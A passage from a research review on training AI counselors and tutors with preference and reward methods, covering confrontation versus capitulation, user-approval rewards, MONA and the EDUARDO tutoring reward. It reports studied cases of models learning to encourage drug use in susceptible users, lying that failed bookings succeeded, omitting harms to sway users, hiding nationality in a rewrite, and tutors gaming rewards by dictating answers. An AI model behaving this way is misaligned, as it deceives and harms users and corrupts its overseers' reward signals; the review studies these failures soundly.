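A score of 2 or 3 counts as high. A reply that scores high on both persistence and attunement rolls with resistance. A reply that is high only on persistence is confrontation, and one that is high only on attunement is capitulation. If both scores are low, Chen and colleagues call the reply a collapse. A lecture can still score 3 for persistence, because its faults count against attunement.

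The client statements came from AnnoMI, the collection of counseling demonstrations that MIThinker also used. Chen and colleagues found 452 points at which a client argued against change and set aside 142 of them, on separate topics, for testing. They collected replies from therapists in the good sessions, from a language model told to counsel well or badly, and from the models they planned to train. A judge scored all 4,909 replies.

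In every preference pair, the preferred reply scored high on both persistence and attunement. The training sets differed only in the rejected replies, which were confrontations in one set, capitulations in another and mixtures of the two in the rest. In one pair, a client doesn't know where to begin. The preferred reply says this makes sense and asks what feels most important right now. The rejected reply tells the client to set a quit date within a week or two and recommends an inpatient program. Both score 3 for persistence, but the rejected reply scores 0 for attunement.

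In a pair from the capitulation set, a client loves their morning coffee. The preferred reply reflects how much the ritual means to them, while the rejected one suggests leaving the habit alone because it brings so much joy.

### What each penalty did

Before training, all three models confronted clients far more often than they capitulated.

| Model | Rolls with resistance | Confronts | Capitulates | Collapses |
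|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 52% | 35% | 8.5% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31% | 60% | 3% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55% | 24% | 7% | 14% |

These samples came from a setting that makes word choice more random and produces more faults. In the tests, the models always chose the most likely next word, and the untrained Qwen3 rolled with resistance 85 percent of the time. It averaged 2.92 out of 3 for persistence, which left little room to measure improvement.

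Chen and colleagues therefore had a judge compare each trained model's reply with the untrained model's reply to the same client. The judge came from a different model family than either the model that wrote the scripted replies or the model that labeled the training pairs. After the penalty on confrontation, Qwen3 had 136 wins, 69 ties and 221 losses for persistence. Counting each tie as half a win, its win rate was (136 + 34.5) / 426, or 0.40, where 0.5 would mean no change.

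| Model | Penalty on confrontation: persistence | Penalty on confrontation: attunement | Penalty on capitulation: persistence | Penalty on capitulation: attunement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.39 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.51 |

Penalizing confrontation lowered persistence in all nine training runs, three for each model. Attunement rose on Qwen3 and rose less on Llama. Qwen2.5 showed no measurable improvement. The Qwen3 result held when a different judge labeled the training pairs.

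The loss was small in absolute terms. In the only run with published absolute scores, Qwen3's average persistence stayed at 2.92 and its attunement rose from 2.25 to 2.39. About 86 percent of its replies still counted as rolling with resistance, so the win rates mostly reflect differences between replies that both meet that standard.

But some of those differences matter. One client said they didn't chug beer but had five or six over an evening. The untrained Qwen3 replied that this can still be binge drinking and asked how the client felt about that. The trained version called the client's remark a good point and agreed that the way of drinking mattered, not the total. The judge's persistence score fell only from 3 to 2, which seems generous because the scale gives 0 to a reply that accepts a harmful view as simply correct.

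In a better exchange, a student said their behavior was normal at university. The untrained model asked whether they had thought about their health, relationships and schoolwork. The trained model said it was okay not to be concerned and good that they were talking about it, which raised the attunement score from 1 to 3.

Part of the change in Qwen3 was a drop in directive phrases, from 31 to 22 percent of replies. These phrases include "you should" but also "have you considered," which can be a gentle way to bring up change. Llama instead made more reflections, and Qwen2.5's wording hardly changed on any of the counts, even though it lost as much persistence as the others.

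Chen and colleagues also loosened DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model, which they call the *KL anchor*. (KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ.) In single runs on Qwen3, lowering the penalty's strength, $\beta$, from 0.5 to 0.3 left the win rates at 0.38 for persistence and 0.61 for attunement. Lowering it to 0.05 moved the model further in the same direction, with win rates of 0.26 and 0.73.

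### Why penalizing capitulation did little

The models seldom capitulated, so the penalty for capitulating had little behavior to change. Unlike *on-policy* examples, which the model in training writes itself, scripted examples can show faults that the model almost never commits. The DPO loss can fall a long way on these examples without any visible effect on the model's behavior.

Suppose capitulations make up 0.01 percent of a model's replies, and training makes them a hundred times rarer. If we treat each kind of reply as a single message and ignore any rise in good replies, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.10 with $\beta$ at 0.5, but only about one reply in 10,000 changes. If confrontations make up 35 percent of replies and training halves them, the loss falls only to 0.53, but about one reply in six changes.

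Chen and colleagues describe this pattern in a pilot that used only scripted bad replies. The model learned to rank about 80 percent of the pairs correctly, but its own replies hardly changed. However, the pilot also trained for one pass through the data instead of three, at half the learning rate. The paper attributes the pilot results to the small update in one place and to the scripted replies in another, but the pilot can't distinguish between the two explanations.

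Other research makes the on-policy explanation plausible. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (2024) that training on a model's own samples helps most when the best replies are ones it rarely writes. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) argues that lowering the probability of an already improbable reply helps little further and can make good replies less likely too. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a similar reason for the advantage of on-policy DPO: the model is more likely to assign high probability to rejected replies it wrote itself, so lowering their probability does less damage to other replies.

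The experiment was still a weak test of penalizing capitulation. The training set had only 20 pairs for Qwen2.5 and 47 for Llama, and well over half of those models' test comparisons were ties. The trained Llama model won 17 comparisons for persistence and lost 36, so the penalty may have slightly reduced the persistence it was meant to protect.

Qwen3's set had 499 pairs, but only about 150 of the 1,808 replies sampled from Qwen3 were capitulations, so the set probably relied on scripted replies or reused the same capitulations. These results don't show how the penalty would affect a model that often gives in.

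How often a model commits a fault also doesn't predict how much persistence it loses when training penalizes that fault. Qwen2.5 confronted clients more than twice as often as Llama, but the two lost almost the same amount.

### Was the penalty responsible?

Chen and colleagues conclude that optimizing against confrontation causes the loss of persistence, and that a model can become more attuned without that loss. Their main evidence comes from Qwen3 with no extra training and one sentence added to its prompt, which instructed it to reflect the client's position and honor their autonomy without arguing, while keeping the session's direction open. The table gives win rates with 95 percent confidence intervals.

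| Qwen3-8B | Persistence | Attunement |
|---|---|---|
| Added sentence, no training | 0.45 (0.37–0.53) | 0.81 (0.74–0.87) |
| Imitating the preferred replies | 0.35 (0.28–0.43) | 0.52 (0.44–0.60) |
| DPO against both faults equally | 0.42 (0.34–0.51) | 0.58 (0.50–0.66) |
| DPO against confrontation | 0.40 (0.35–0.45) | 0.61 (0.56–0.65) |

The prompt clearly raised attunement more than DPO did. But its interval for persistence overlaps with DPO's, so it may have reduced persistence just as much. The prompt also had an advantage in the test, because the judge had to pick the reply that better "honors the client's autonomy," and the prompt used nearly the same words. Still, as with TherapyGym, developers should try a better prompt before paying for training.

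The imitation result is harder to reconcile with the conclusion. That model was trained only on good replies, with no confrontational ones to avoid, yet its persistence fell at least as much as the DPO model's.

*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured another fault, how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. DPO raised the rate from 12 to 32 percent, although the pairs contained no examples of this behavior. Imitating the preferred replies alone produced less than half of that increase, so most of it came from the contrast between preferred and rejected replies. In the counseling experiment, however, the preferred replies alone may have caused much of the loss.

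Good counselors don't press the goal in every reply. Therapists in AnnoMI's good sessions averaged 1.66 for persistence when clients argued against change, compared with 1.95 in the poor sessions. The untrained Qwen3 averaged 2.92, far above both, though these averages may come from different judges. Some of the persistence it lost in training may therefore be a move toward good practice, since a counselor can return to the goal in a later turn. This doesn't excuse the beer reply, which endorsed the client's reasoning instead of reflecting it.

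The pairs may also have accidentally favored less persistent replies. Both 2 and 3 count as high, so a preferred reply that scored 2 for persistence could be paired with a rejected, confrontational reply that scored 3. The rule used for the health coach DACT would exclude such pairs, because it required the preferred message to score at least as well as the rejected one on every rating. Better preferred replies might also help. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that the quality of preferred replies limits what DPO can achieve, and that making rejected replies worse adds little once they clearly differ from the preferred ones.

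### Making the judge quote its evidence

Goal persistence was the harder scale to judge. At first, two judges often disagreed about whether a reply was drifting (a 1) or implicitly keeping the goal alive (a 2), with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.33 on that boundary. Chen and colleagues then allowed a score of 2 or 3 only if the judge could quote the words that kept the topic alive. For example, "part of you misses waking up without a hangover" qualifies, but "That sounds really hard" does not. Agreement rose to 0.60.

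The two figures come from different sets of replies, and the new instructions also told the judge to work through the decision in steps. Agreement on attunement, whose instructions didn't change, fell from 0.86 to 0.74 between the two sets. The second set was apparently no easier to judge, so the new instructions probably helped. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) also reports that a rubric judge did worse without an evidence requirement. Chen and colleagues might gain more by asking for the quote before the score, since that order worked better for Pillai and colleagues.

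Judges can come to agree more with each other without agreeing more with people. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) rewrote the rubric clauses on which five judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.07, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change.

In the counseling study, three people with two years of counseling training each scored 96 replies. Their average agreement was 0.42 for attunement and 0.13 for persistence. Two of them agreed fairly well on persistence, at 0.65, while the third gave high scores to assertive replies. Chen and colleagues say this coder confused persistence with pushiness. But the reply demanding a quit date scores 3 on their scale, so the coder may have been applying the scale as written.

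The coders also compared 50 pairs of replies. Excluding ties, most coders chose the same reply as the judge in 76 percent of pairs for persistence and 71 percent for attunement. This agreement is more relevant to the main results, which also come from comparisons. Random errors by the judge would pull win rates toward 0.5, so they can't explain a drop in all nine runs. If the judge consistently preferred assertive wording, that could explain part of the drop.

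### Penalizing both faults

Chen and colleagues recommend penalizing both faults, but none of their own mixtures of rejected replies raised attunement without lowering persistence. As the share of confrontations among those replies rose from none to all, Qwen3's persistence fell steadily from 0.52 to 0.40. If the capitulations had little effect on training, adding them could only weaken the penalty on confrontation.

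Balanced training has worked where both faults were common in the data. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, had language models debate trivia questions and built DPO pairs from the results. Before training, Llama 3.1 70B adopted false claims in 61 percent of cases. Training only on pairs that rewarded accepting a correction raised this to 86 percent. Training only on pairs that rewarded resisting a false claim lowered it to 15 percent, but the model also rejected good corrections. An equal mix lowered the rate to 23 percent and gave the best overall accuracy on a test that required both skills. But trivia questions have correct answers, so it is much easier to tell when a model should change its answer.

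Larger models may also have different faults from the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in this experiment. *When Clients Stop Following* (Qin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested counselors on simulated clients whose resistance depends on their beliefs and on what the counselor does. Large general models such as GPT-5.4 mostly explained psychology and asked for information instead of addressing the resistance. Qin and colleagues call this avoidance, but a language-model judge gave these models the highest scores. The study's human experts rated only specialized counseling models, so they didn't directly check that interpretation. Avoiding resistance also isn't quite the same as giving up the goal. But if large models tend to evade conflict, a penalty on confrontation could make that worse, and a penalty on capitulation would apply to more of their responses.

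## Where rubric scores, judged helpfulness and user approval part ways

The beer drinker in the July 2026 experiment might well have given a thumbs-up to the reply that called their remark a good point. A rater judging general helpfulness might find the reply warm and relevant. But an expert in motivational interviewing would object that it endorses the drinker's reasoning.

Helpfulness can therefore mean at least three things. *User approval* is the student's or client's rating. *Judged helpfulness* is a general rating by a person or language model outside the conversation. *Suitable help* is the kind and amount of help an expert thinks this person needs at this moment. A rude or confusing reply scores poorly on all three, but scores can differ for replies that flatter, withhold an answer or give unwelcome advice.

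### Training on the user's approval

User approval appeals to developers because it costs nothing to collect and reflects what customers want. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied how training on it changes a model. They trained Llama 3 8B on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, with a method that resembles DPO but needs only single replies marked good or bad, not pairs. After each round of training, the updated model talked to simulated users again and received new ratings.

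In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as drug use and expresses a strong wish to give in to it. The model writes one reply, and the user rates it. The model had already been through safety training, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage drug use, violence and theft. This is unsurprising, because the researchers had set up these users to reward encouragement.

In a second experiment, only 2 percent of the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, and their background descriptions implied that they were gullible or too dependent on it. The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users while still giving the others appropriate advice. It also did so when the descriptions didn't call anyone gullible.

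Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose every user gives 1 to the kind of reply they like and 0 to the other kind.

| What the model does | Approval from the 2% | Approval from the 98% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| Encourages everyone | 1 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

Targeting earns the most reward but raises average approval by only 0.02, so a company tracking average satisfaction would see a slight improvement. Standard benchmarks for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and toxicity didn't reveal the problem either, because the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users scored the same as the original.

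Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training did little, even when it made up three quarters of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but it backfired in a travel-booking setting, where the model had learned to falsely tell users that failed bookings had succeeded. With the filter, the model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

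All the users were language models, so the experiment can't show how many real people would reward harmful replies. It does show that a model can learn during training to identify such people, if they exist and can be recognized from what they write.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o whose training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model validated doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI had released it because users in a small trial liked it, even though some expert testers felt its behavior was slightly off. The company believes that several changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check, so the ratings were probably only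 part of the cause.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for replies that could distort a user's beliefs or take over the user's value judgments and personal decisions. Severe cases of distorted beliefs, the most common type, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those with moderate or severe signs of these problems got a thumbs-up more often than average.

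Approval fell well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message the model had written. Many of these users said they regretted it. When users had come to believe something false, approval stayed above average. Ratings can therefore reflect only the harms that users notice. However, users choose which conversations to rate, and nobody knows how they would have rated a different reply.

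*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) summarizes an experiment by Sabour and colleagues that supports the same conclusion. Giving GPT-4o advisers a hidden objective made participants' odds of choosing an inferior option five to eight times higher, but participants still rated the advisers as helpful.

### What outside raters reward

A rater outside the conversation has less reason to enjoy flattery. Sharma, McCain and colleagues tested whether such a rater would give lower scores to replies that take over the user's judgment. They used a preference model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless replies, and wrote 360 prompts in which a user invites an AI to confirm a belief or make a decision for them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each prompt, and the preference model picked the best from larger and larger subsets. If it scored replies that took over the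 user's judgment lower, it would have picked fewer of them as the subsets grew.

The share of such replies hardly changed. Raw approval appeared to favor them, and the general rating was better but offered no real protection. The labels were noisy, though, because the grader sometimes classified identical advice differently when one version added a phrase such as "but you know best."

In tutoring, a general rating can favor giving answers away. *Auditable Release Control for Pedagogical Leakage in LLM Tutors* (2026) describes a gate that checks a tutor's replies before the student sees them. Three people rated 120 pairs of conversations, with and without the gate, without knowing which was which. The gate lowered the rate of answer leakage by about 14 percentage points, but it also lowered every rater's helpfulness score by 0.53 to 0.75 points on a five-point scale. The raters may have missed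 the answers, or the gate's replacement messages may have been bland. Either way, training on these helpfulness scores alone would favor the leakier replies.

"Helpful" can also have a much narrower meaning. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained TutorRL using a "helpful" verdict that covered only the style of the conversation.

General ratings may depend heavily on tone and clarity because those are easy to see in a transcript. In *Automating Pedagogical Evaluation of LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Pauzi, Dodman and Mavrikis (2025) had twelve people and a version of Google's LearnLM answer yes-or-no questions about short tutoring dialogues. The table shows how well the model's answers agreed with the people's, corrected for chance (1 is perfect agreement).

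| Question about the tutor | Typical agreement |
|---|---|
| Is the tone encouraging? | 0.97 |
| Is it clear what the student should do next? | 0.83 |
| Does the tutor help without giving the answer? | 0.62 |
| Is the conversation natural? | 0.39 |
| Does the tutor show that it noticed the mistake? | 0.28 |
| Does the tutor recognize the mistake? | 0.20 |

A reward from this judge would train tone and clear instructions far more accurately than it would train diagnosis. But the pilot was small, GPT-4o wrote all the dialogues, and only two of the raters had a background in education. The pattern depends on the judge, since GPT-4 was poor at recognizing a positive tone in the 2024 study of math feedback.

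### Help that suits the moment

A rubric for tutoring avoids some of these problems because it names the behavior to reward. But many rubrics treat withholding the answer as right in every situation. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026) evaluates AI tutors in a university programming course and labels each reply by whether it reveals the final answer. The desired label is always "no." Learning Commons' *Withholding Answers*, an automated evaluator updated in July 2026, rewards feedback that guides a student's revision with hints or questions, without supplying the missing evidence or rewriting the student's work.

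A tutor can't satisfy either rubric just by refusing to help, because both also reward guidance. But the *Missing Evaluation Axis* labels don't depend on how many times the student has tried and failed, so a full explanation that reveals the answer always counts against the tutor.

*When Help is Unhelpful* (Zhang, Ross and colleagues, 2026) judges tutoring by a standard that depends on the student. For its benchmark, TutorMoments, 27 experienced math educators studied transcripts of real online lessons with children in grades 2 to 7. They marked moments when the tutor should have made the work easier to approach ("scaffolding") or more demanding ("pushing for rigor"), for example by asking the student to explain a correct answer. About three or four educators judged each moment, and the majority decided what the tutor should have done.

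In one example, a student started a new problem and said they didn't need help, but the tutor led them through all the steps with guiding questions anyway. A teacher described this as over-scaffolding, because the student couldn't try the problem alone and the tutor couldn't find out what the student understood. The tutor would probably have received full marks on a rubric that only rewards asking questions over giving answers.

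The benchmark has 520 of these moments, half scaffolding and half rigor. An AI tutor reads the real lesson up to that point and writes three messages, with a simulated student replying in between. A judge, Claude Opus 4.8, describes what the tutor did and labels it. The tutor succeeds at a scaffolding moment if it gives support, but not too much, and at a rigor moment if it challenges the student without giving too much support.

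Each tutor took the test with two prompts. The plain prompt told it to use everything it knew about great tutoring, and the detailed prompt explained when to support the student and when to challenge them.

| Success rate | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffolding moments, plain prompt | 62% | 73% | 27% |
| Scaffolding moments, detailed prompt | 86% | 90% | 77% |
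| Rigor moments, plain prompt | 21% | 22% | 5% |
| Rigor moments, detailed prompt | 83% | 71% | 53% |
| Avoids excessive help, plain prompt | 46% | 55% | 17% |
| Avoids excessive help, detailed prompt | 90% | 85% | 67% |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5.5 gave too much help in 83 percent of the moments, so rubrics that favor withholding help target the more common fault. The human tutors succeeded at 46 percent of scaffolding moments and 18 percent of rigor moments. These rates probably understate their skill, because the researchers told the teachers to look for moments that went badly.

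A tutor can also do well without adapting to the student at all. If it always gives a hint and then asks for an explanation, it can succeed at both kinds of moment. Zhang, Ross and colleagues therefore also measured how much a tutor's mix of moves differs between the two, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

$$D(R \,\|\, S) = \sum_a R(a)\,\log\frac{R(a)}{S(a)}$$

$R(a)$ is the share of a tutor's moves at rigor moments that are of type $a$, and $S(a)$ is the share at scaffolding moments. A tutor that uses the same mix of moves at both kinds of moments scores 0. If a tutor has only two moves and splits them 60–40 at rigor moments and 40–60 at scaffolding moments, the divergence is 0.08 with natural logarithms.

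Human tutors scored 0.18. The detailed prompt quadrupled Claude Opus 4.8's success at rigor moments, but its divergence stayed at 0.18. The prompt seems to have made the model challenge students more in general, without making it much better at choosing when to do so. Claude Sonnet 4.6's divergence rose from 0.13 to 0.35, so that model adapted more.

The labels are uncertain too. When several teachers said whether a moment called for scaffolding or rigor, they all agreed in 68 percent of cases for scaffolding and 63 percent for rigor. The judge detected only 55 percent of the pushes for rigor that teachers had described. When the judge reported excessive help, at least one teacher had mentioned it in 72 percent of cases, but two or more had in only 36 percent. Zhang, Ross and colleagues haven't yet tested whether students learn more from tutors with higher scores.

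Using TutorMoments as a training reward would be harder than using it as a test. Teachers labeled a fixed set of moments in finished lessons, but an AI tutor in training would keep creating moments no teacher had labeled. A judge would have to decide what each student needed, and Adak and colleagues found much less evidence for fitting help to the learner than for good tutoring behavior in general.

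### The case for scoring each message by expert standards

Despite these problems, expert scores for single messages give a model less incentive than user approval does to make users easier to please, because each message is scored on its own merits. Uesato and colleagues made this point about process feedback in general.

*MONA*, the training method that combines short-sighted optimization with an overseer's approval, makes this argument precise. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses the action at step $t$ that maximizes the first sum below, while MONA maximizes the second:

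$$\text{Ordinary: } r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots \qquad\qquad \text{MONA: } r_t^{I} + r_t^{A}$$

The discount $\gamma$ sets how much later rewards count. $r_t^I$ is the immediate reward, and $r_t^A$ is the overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later, made without seeing what happens. In the ordinary sum, a message that makes a client more agreeable can raise every later term. MONA's sum has no later terms, so training gives the model no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The model still has an incentive to make the current step look good to the overseer.

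Another experiment by Williams and colleagues shows the kind of manipulation this should prevent. A simulated user asks whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Users who go ahead enjoy it at first and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, which made users much more likely to go ahead. An expert would mark down the first message for that omission, and the user's later enjoyment wouldn't affect its score.

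Scoring messages one at a time isn't enough. In the therapy setting, each conversation had only one reply, and the model still learned to encourage drug use because the user supplied the score. *MONA* likewise warns that the method cannot prevent sycophancy within a single reply. The argument therefore depends on both expert criteria, which keep the user's pleasure out of the current score, and turn-level scoring, which keeps out the user's later reactions.

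Experts outside the conversation are also harder for a model to target. As Williams and colleagues point out, a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it, whereas users reveal a lot about themselves. Using a single language-model judge loses part of this advantage, because the same judge scores every message and training can exploit its quirks. The trained model may then counsel badly, but its reward doesn't depend on finding susceptible clients.

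Two cases suggest that adding expert standards to user approval works less well than replacing it, but the evidence is indirect. Williams and colleagues used judges to filter conversations, then rewarded the remaining ones based on user approval, so they didn't test expert scores as a replacement. In their booking experiment, user approval still rewarded any manipulation that got past the filter. OpenAI also combined user ratings with other rewards. A proper test would train the same counselor on expert scores alone, with the same susceptible users.

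### How the user's reaction gets back into the score

An expert rubric gives less protection against rewarding user approval when it scores whole conversations. The judge reads the client's words as well as the counselor's, and may mistake the client's warm agreement for better counseling. Training then rewards every message that helped produce the agreement, whether or not it persuaded the client honestly.

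Adding later scores to a turn-level reward has a similar effect. In DACT, the health-coaching system, the score a coach can earn for asking about change is limited when the client is emotional. Because each message also gets credit for later scores, the coach could gain by steering clients away from showing emotion. The results don't show the coach doing this. Calming a distressed client can be good practice, but the reward can't distinguish it from discouraging the client from speaking openly.

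Simulated reactions can bring back the same incentive. In one of *MONA*'s experiments, a model rewrites a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decides whether to approve the loan from the rewritten version alone. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would earn more reward. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its rewrite, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. The model trained with MONA did not learn to do this.

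The researchers then scored the summary by giving it to a fixed copy of the decision-making model and rewarding the outcome, instead of asking an overseer whether it looked good. The model being trained again learned to hide the nationality, even though training still optimized only one step ahead. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces a different MONA experiment, also notes that the protection may weaken as approval depends more on outcomes.

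Some tutoring and counseling rewards score a single message by simulating what happens after it. Shi and colleagues simulate up to ten further turns before scoring a tutor's reply, and MICA scores a supportive message by how it changes a simulated user's emotional needs. If the simulated user responds well to flattery, flattery will earn a high score.

Leaving outcomes out has drawbacks, however. *MONA* discusses a proposal by Liang and colleagues to show raters the simulated consequences of a reply, so they can see when pleasant advice ends badly. That could reduce sycophancy in single replies, which the MONA method can't do. Simulated outcomes can also make a tutor more effective, as they did in Shi and colleagues' study. *MONA* doesn't recommend its method for current systems, because it may reduce performance and better monitoring should come first.

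Whether to include a person's reaction in the reward should probably depend on how easily it can be manipulated. The case for leaving it out is stronger in counseling than in math tutoring, because a counselor can flatter a client into saying that they feel better or intend to change. A math test is a fairly safe outcome to reward as long as the student can't copy the answer, since flattery doesn't help a student solve an equation.

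### The right form at the wrong time

Expert scores for single messages can still reward messages that only look like good practice. For example, a tutor who asks "What do you get when you factor out x?" is also telling the student to factor out x. In an October 2026 study, Macina and colleagues instructed their leakage judge to treat such a question as if the tutor had stated the step. The judge also rejects naming the key method before the student has tried anything, but allows it after an attempt.

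The PEARL judge built by Chang and colleagues is stricter about candidate answers, which it counts as partial leakage if the student only has to check them, and more lenient about summaries, which it doesn't penalize after the student has solved the problem. Both sets of rules make the score depend on what came before the message. They still can't fully determine what the student needs, because after a first attempt one student may need the method and another may be about to find it.

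Diagnosing a learner's misunderstanding is a separate skill from withholding the answer. In *ExplainRoute* (2026), three teaching assistants rated 200 AI replies to learners' explanations of code in an introductory Java course. Nearly all the replies avoided giving away the answer, with average scores of 4.8 to 4.9 out of 5, but the quality of diagnosis varied more. One reply gave the learner a clear next step without revealing the answer, but the raters were less sure that it had correctly identified what the learner misunderstood. Training such a tutor with a reward for withholding answers would improve it little, because almost every reply already earns that reward.

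*The learner who does not learn* (2026) concludes that optimizing a broader teaching metric also made tutoring worse. The study tested a tutor in 2,000 learning scenarios, then fine-tuned an open model to correct the decisions that scored worst. Trained educators compared the model's output from before and after fine-tuning without knowing which was which.

The amount of help a tutor gives may not predict learning well. In Lee and Park's study of university students, it added little to predictions of three later exam scores that already accounted for the students' earlier achievement and their behavior in the dialogues. But nearly all the tutor replies gave a great deal of help, so the study can't show whether withholding more would have helped, or which students would have benefited.

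## Testing the student without the tutor's words, October 2026

If a reward could measure what the student learned, nobody would have to guess how much help the tutor should give. TutorRL's reward was meant to do this, but it came from testing the student on the tutored problem with the whole conversation still in view, so the easiest way to raise the score was to tell the student the answer.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues acknowledged that a better test would be given later and ask students to apply what they had learned to something new. In October 2026, Macina and colleagues put part of that idea into practice with a training method called EDUARDO. Two of the three researchers had also worked on TutorRL. The team trained four tutors, with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters, using the same settings for all four.

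### A new problem and hidden messages

EDUARDO tests the student on a problem that the dialogue didn't cover. During the test, the student sees only its own side of the conversation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the new problems by changing the numbers or story of existing ones while keeping the method. In one tutored problem, *m* is a root of x² − 2x − 7 = 0 and the student has to find m² − 2m + 1. The answer is 8, because m² − 2m = 7. In the variant, *r* is a root of x² − 5x − 4 = 0 and the student has to find r² − 5r + 10, which is 14. The same substitution solves both problems, but remembering the 8 doesn't help. Gemini also solved each variant again in a fresh context, and the researchers kept the variant only if this answer matched the one Gemini first gave for it. They discarded variants that were too easy or that differed greatly in difficulty from the original, and ended up with 8,671 pairs.

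The student is again Llama 3.1 8B, and it stays the same throughout training. It attempts the variant 16 times before tutoring. After the dialogue, the system replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)" and the student makes 16 more attempts.

Suppose the tutored problem is 3x + 5 = 20 and the variant is 4x + 7 = 31. If the tutor explained everything and the student replied "OK, so x = 5," the student begins the test with nothing useful. If the student wrote "I subtract 5 from both sides and then divide by 3," it can still read the method during the test.

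The idea comes from research showing that people remember more of what they produce themselves than of what they read. But a student also keeps the method if it copies the tutor's explanation into its own message. During development, some tutors exploited this by stating the answer and asking the student to repeat it. Others sent messages with no content and received credit for progress the student made alone.

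### From solve rates to a reward

Suppose the student solves the variant in 4 of 16 attempts before the dialogue and in 10 of 16 afterwards, so its solve rate rises from 0.25 to 0.625. EDUARDO divides the rise by the largest rise that was possible:

$$g = \frac{p_{\text{post}} - p_{\text{pre}}}{1 - p_{\text{pre}}} = \frac{0.625 - 0.25}{1 - 0.25} = 0.5$$

The student made half of the possible improvement. A rise from 0.75 to 0.875 would also score 0.5, so a tutor can score as much on a problem the student nearly knows as on a hard one. If the solve rate falls, the score is the new rate minus the old one.

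A positive gain then shrinks if the tutor writes too much. The budget per message is 150 tokens (words or parts of words) of visible text and 512 of private reasoning. If every visible message were twice the budgeted length, the gain of 0.5 would fall to 0.25.

If the true solve rate after the dialogue is 0.625, the rate measured from sixteen attempts will typically be off by about 0.12, which shifts the gain by 0.16. That shift is larger than most differences between the tutors in this study, so the gain from a single dialogue is weak evidence of how good the teaching was.

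### Two gates instead of a weighted penalty

A judge, Qwen3.6-27B, reads what the student could see of the dialogue and decides whether it passes two gates.

The first gate checks whether the tutor gives away the solution. A dialogue fails if the tutor states the final answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or lays out so much of the solution that only arithmetic remains.

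The other gate mainly checks correctness. A dialogue fails if the tutor makes a mathematical error, rejects a correct step, confirms a wrong one or leaves a student's mistake uncorrected at the end. TutorRL's calculator dialogue, which taught 81 when the right answer was 6,561, would fail. A dialogue would also fail if the tutor dictated words for the student to repeat or never engaged with the problem, the tricks that appeared during development.

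The judge votes three times on each gate, and the majority decides. If each vote on a good dialogue had an independent 10 percent chance of being wrong, about 6 percent of good dialogues would fail. Under TutorRL's rule that every verdict must be favorable, about a third would fail.

A dialogue that fails either gate gets −0.2, however much the student improved. The table uses three invented dialogues to compare this rule with a weighted penalty, ignoring the discount for length.

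| Dialogue | Gain | Reward with a weighted penalty of 0.25 | Reward with EDUARDO's gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the answer, and the student improves a lot | 0.50 | 0.25 | −0.20 |
| Guides the student, who improves a little | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Guides the student badly, and the solve rate falls | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

Telling the student the answer earns the most reward under the weighted penalty, but with the gates, a tutor caught doing so can't make up for it. TutorRL's "hard" version already worked this way, so the more important change in EDUARDO is testing the student without the tutor's words.

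The gates have two weaknesses. First, as the last row shows, a tutor that tells the answer still scores higher than one that doesn't tell it but confuses the student badly enough. Second, as in TutorRL's hard version, the tutor learns nothing from a group in which every dialogue fails. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model gave away the solution in 98 percent of test dialogues. At that rate, about 70 percent of groups of 16 would contain no acceptable dialogue. Training still reduced its leakage to 32 percent.

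### Why a reward for learning did not stop the telling

Macina and colleagues retrained the 4-billion-parameter tutor three times, leaving out one part of the method each time. They tested the retrained tutors on 494 new problems, with Gemini 3.1 Pro judging leakage. The last two columns give the tutor's win rate over human tutors on dialogues from MathDial and Eedi, as scored by the MathTutorBench reward model. Eedi is an online platform where trained tutors help middle school students.

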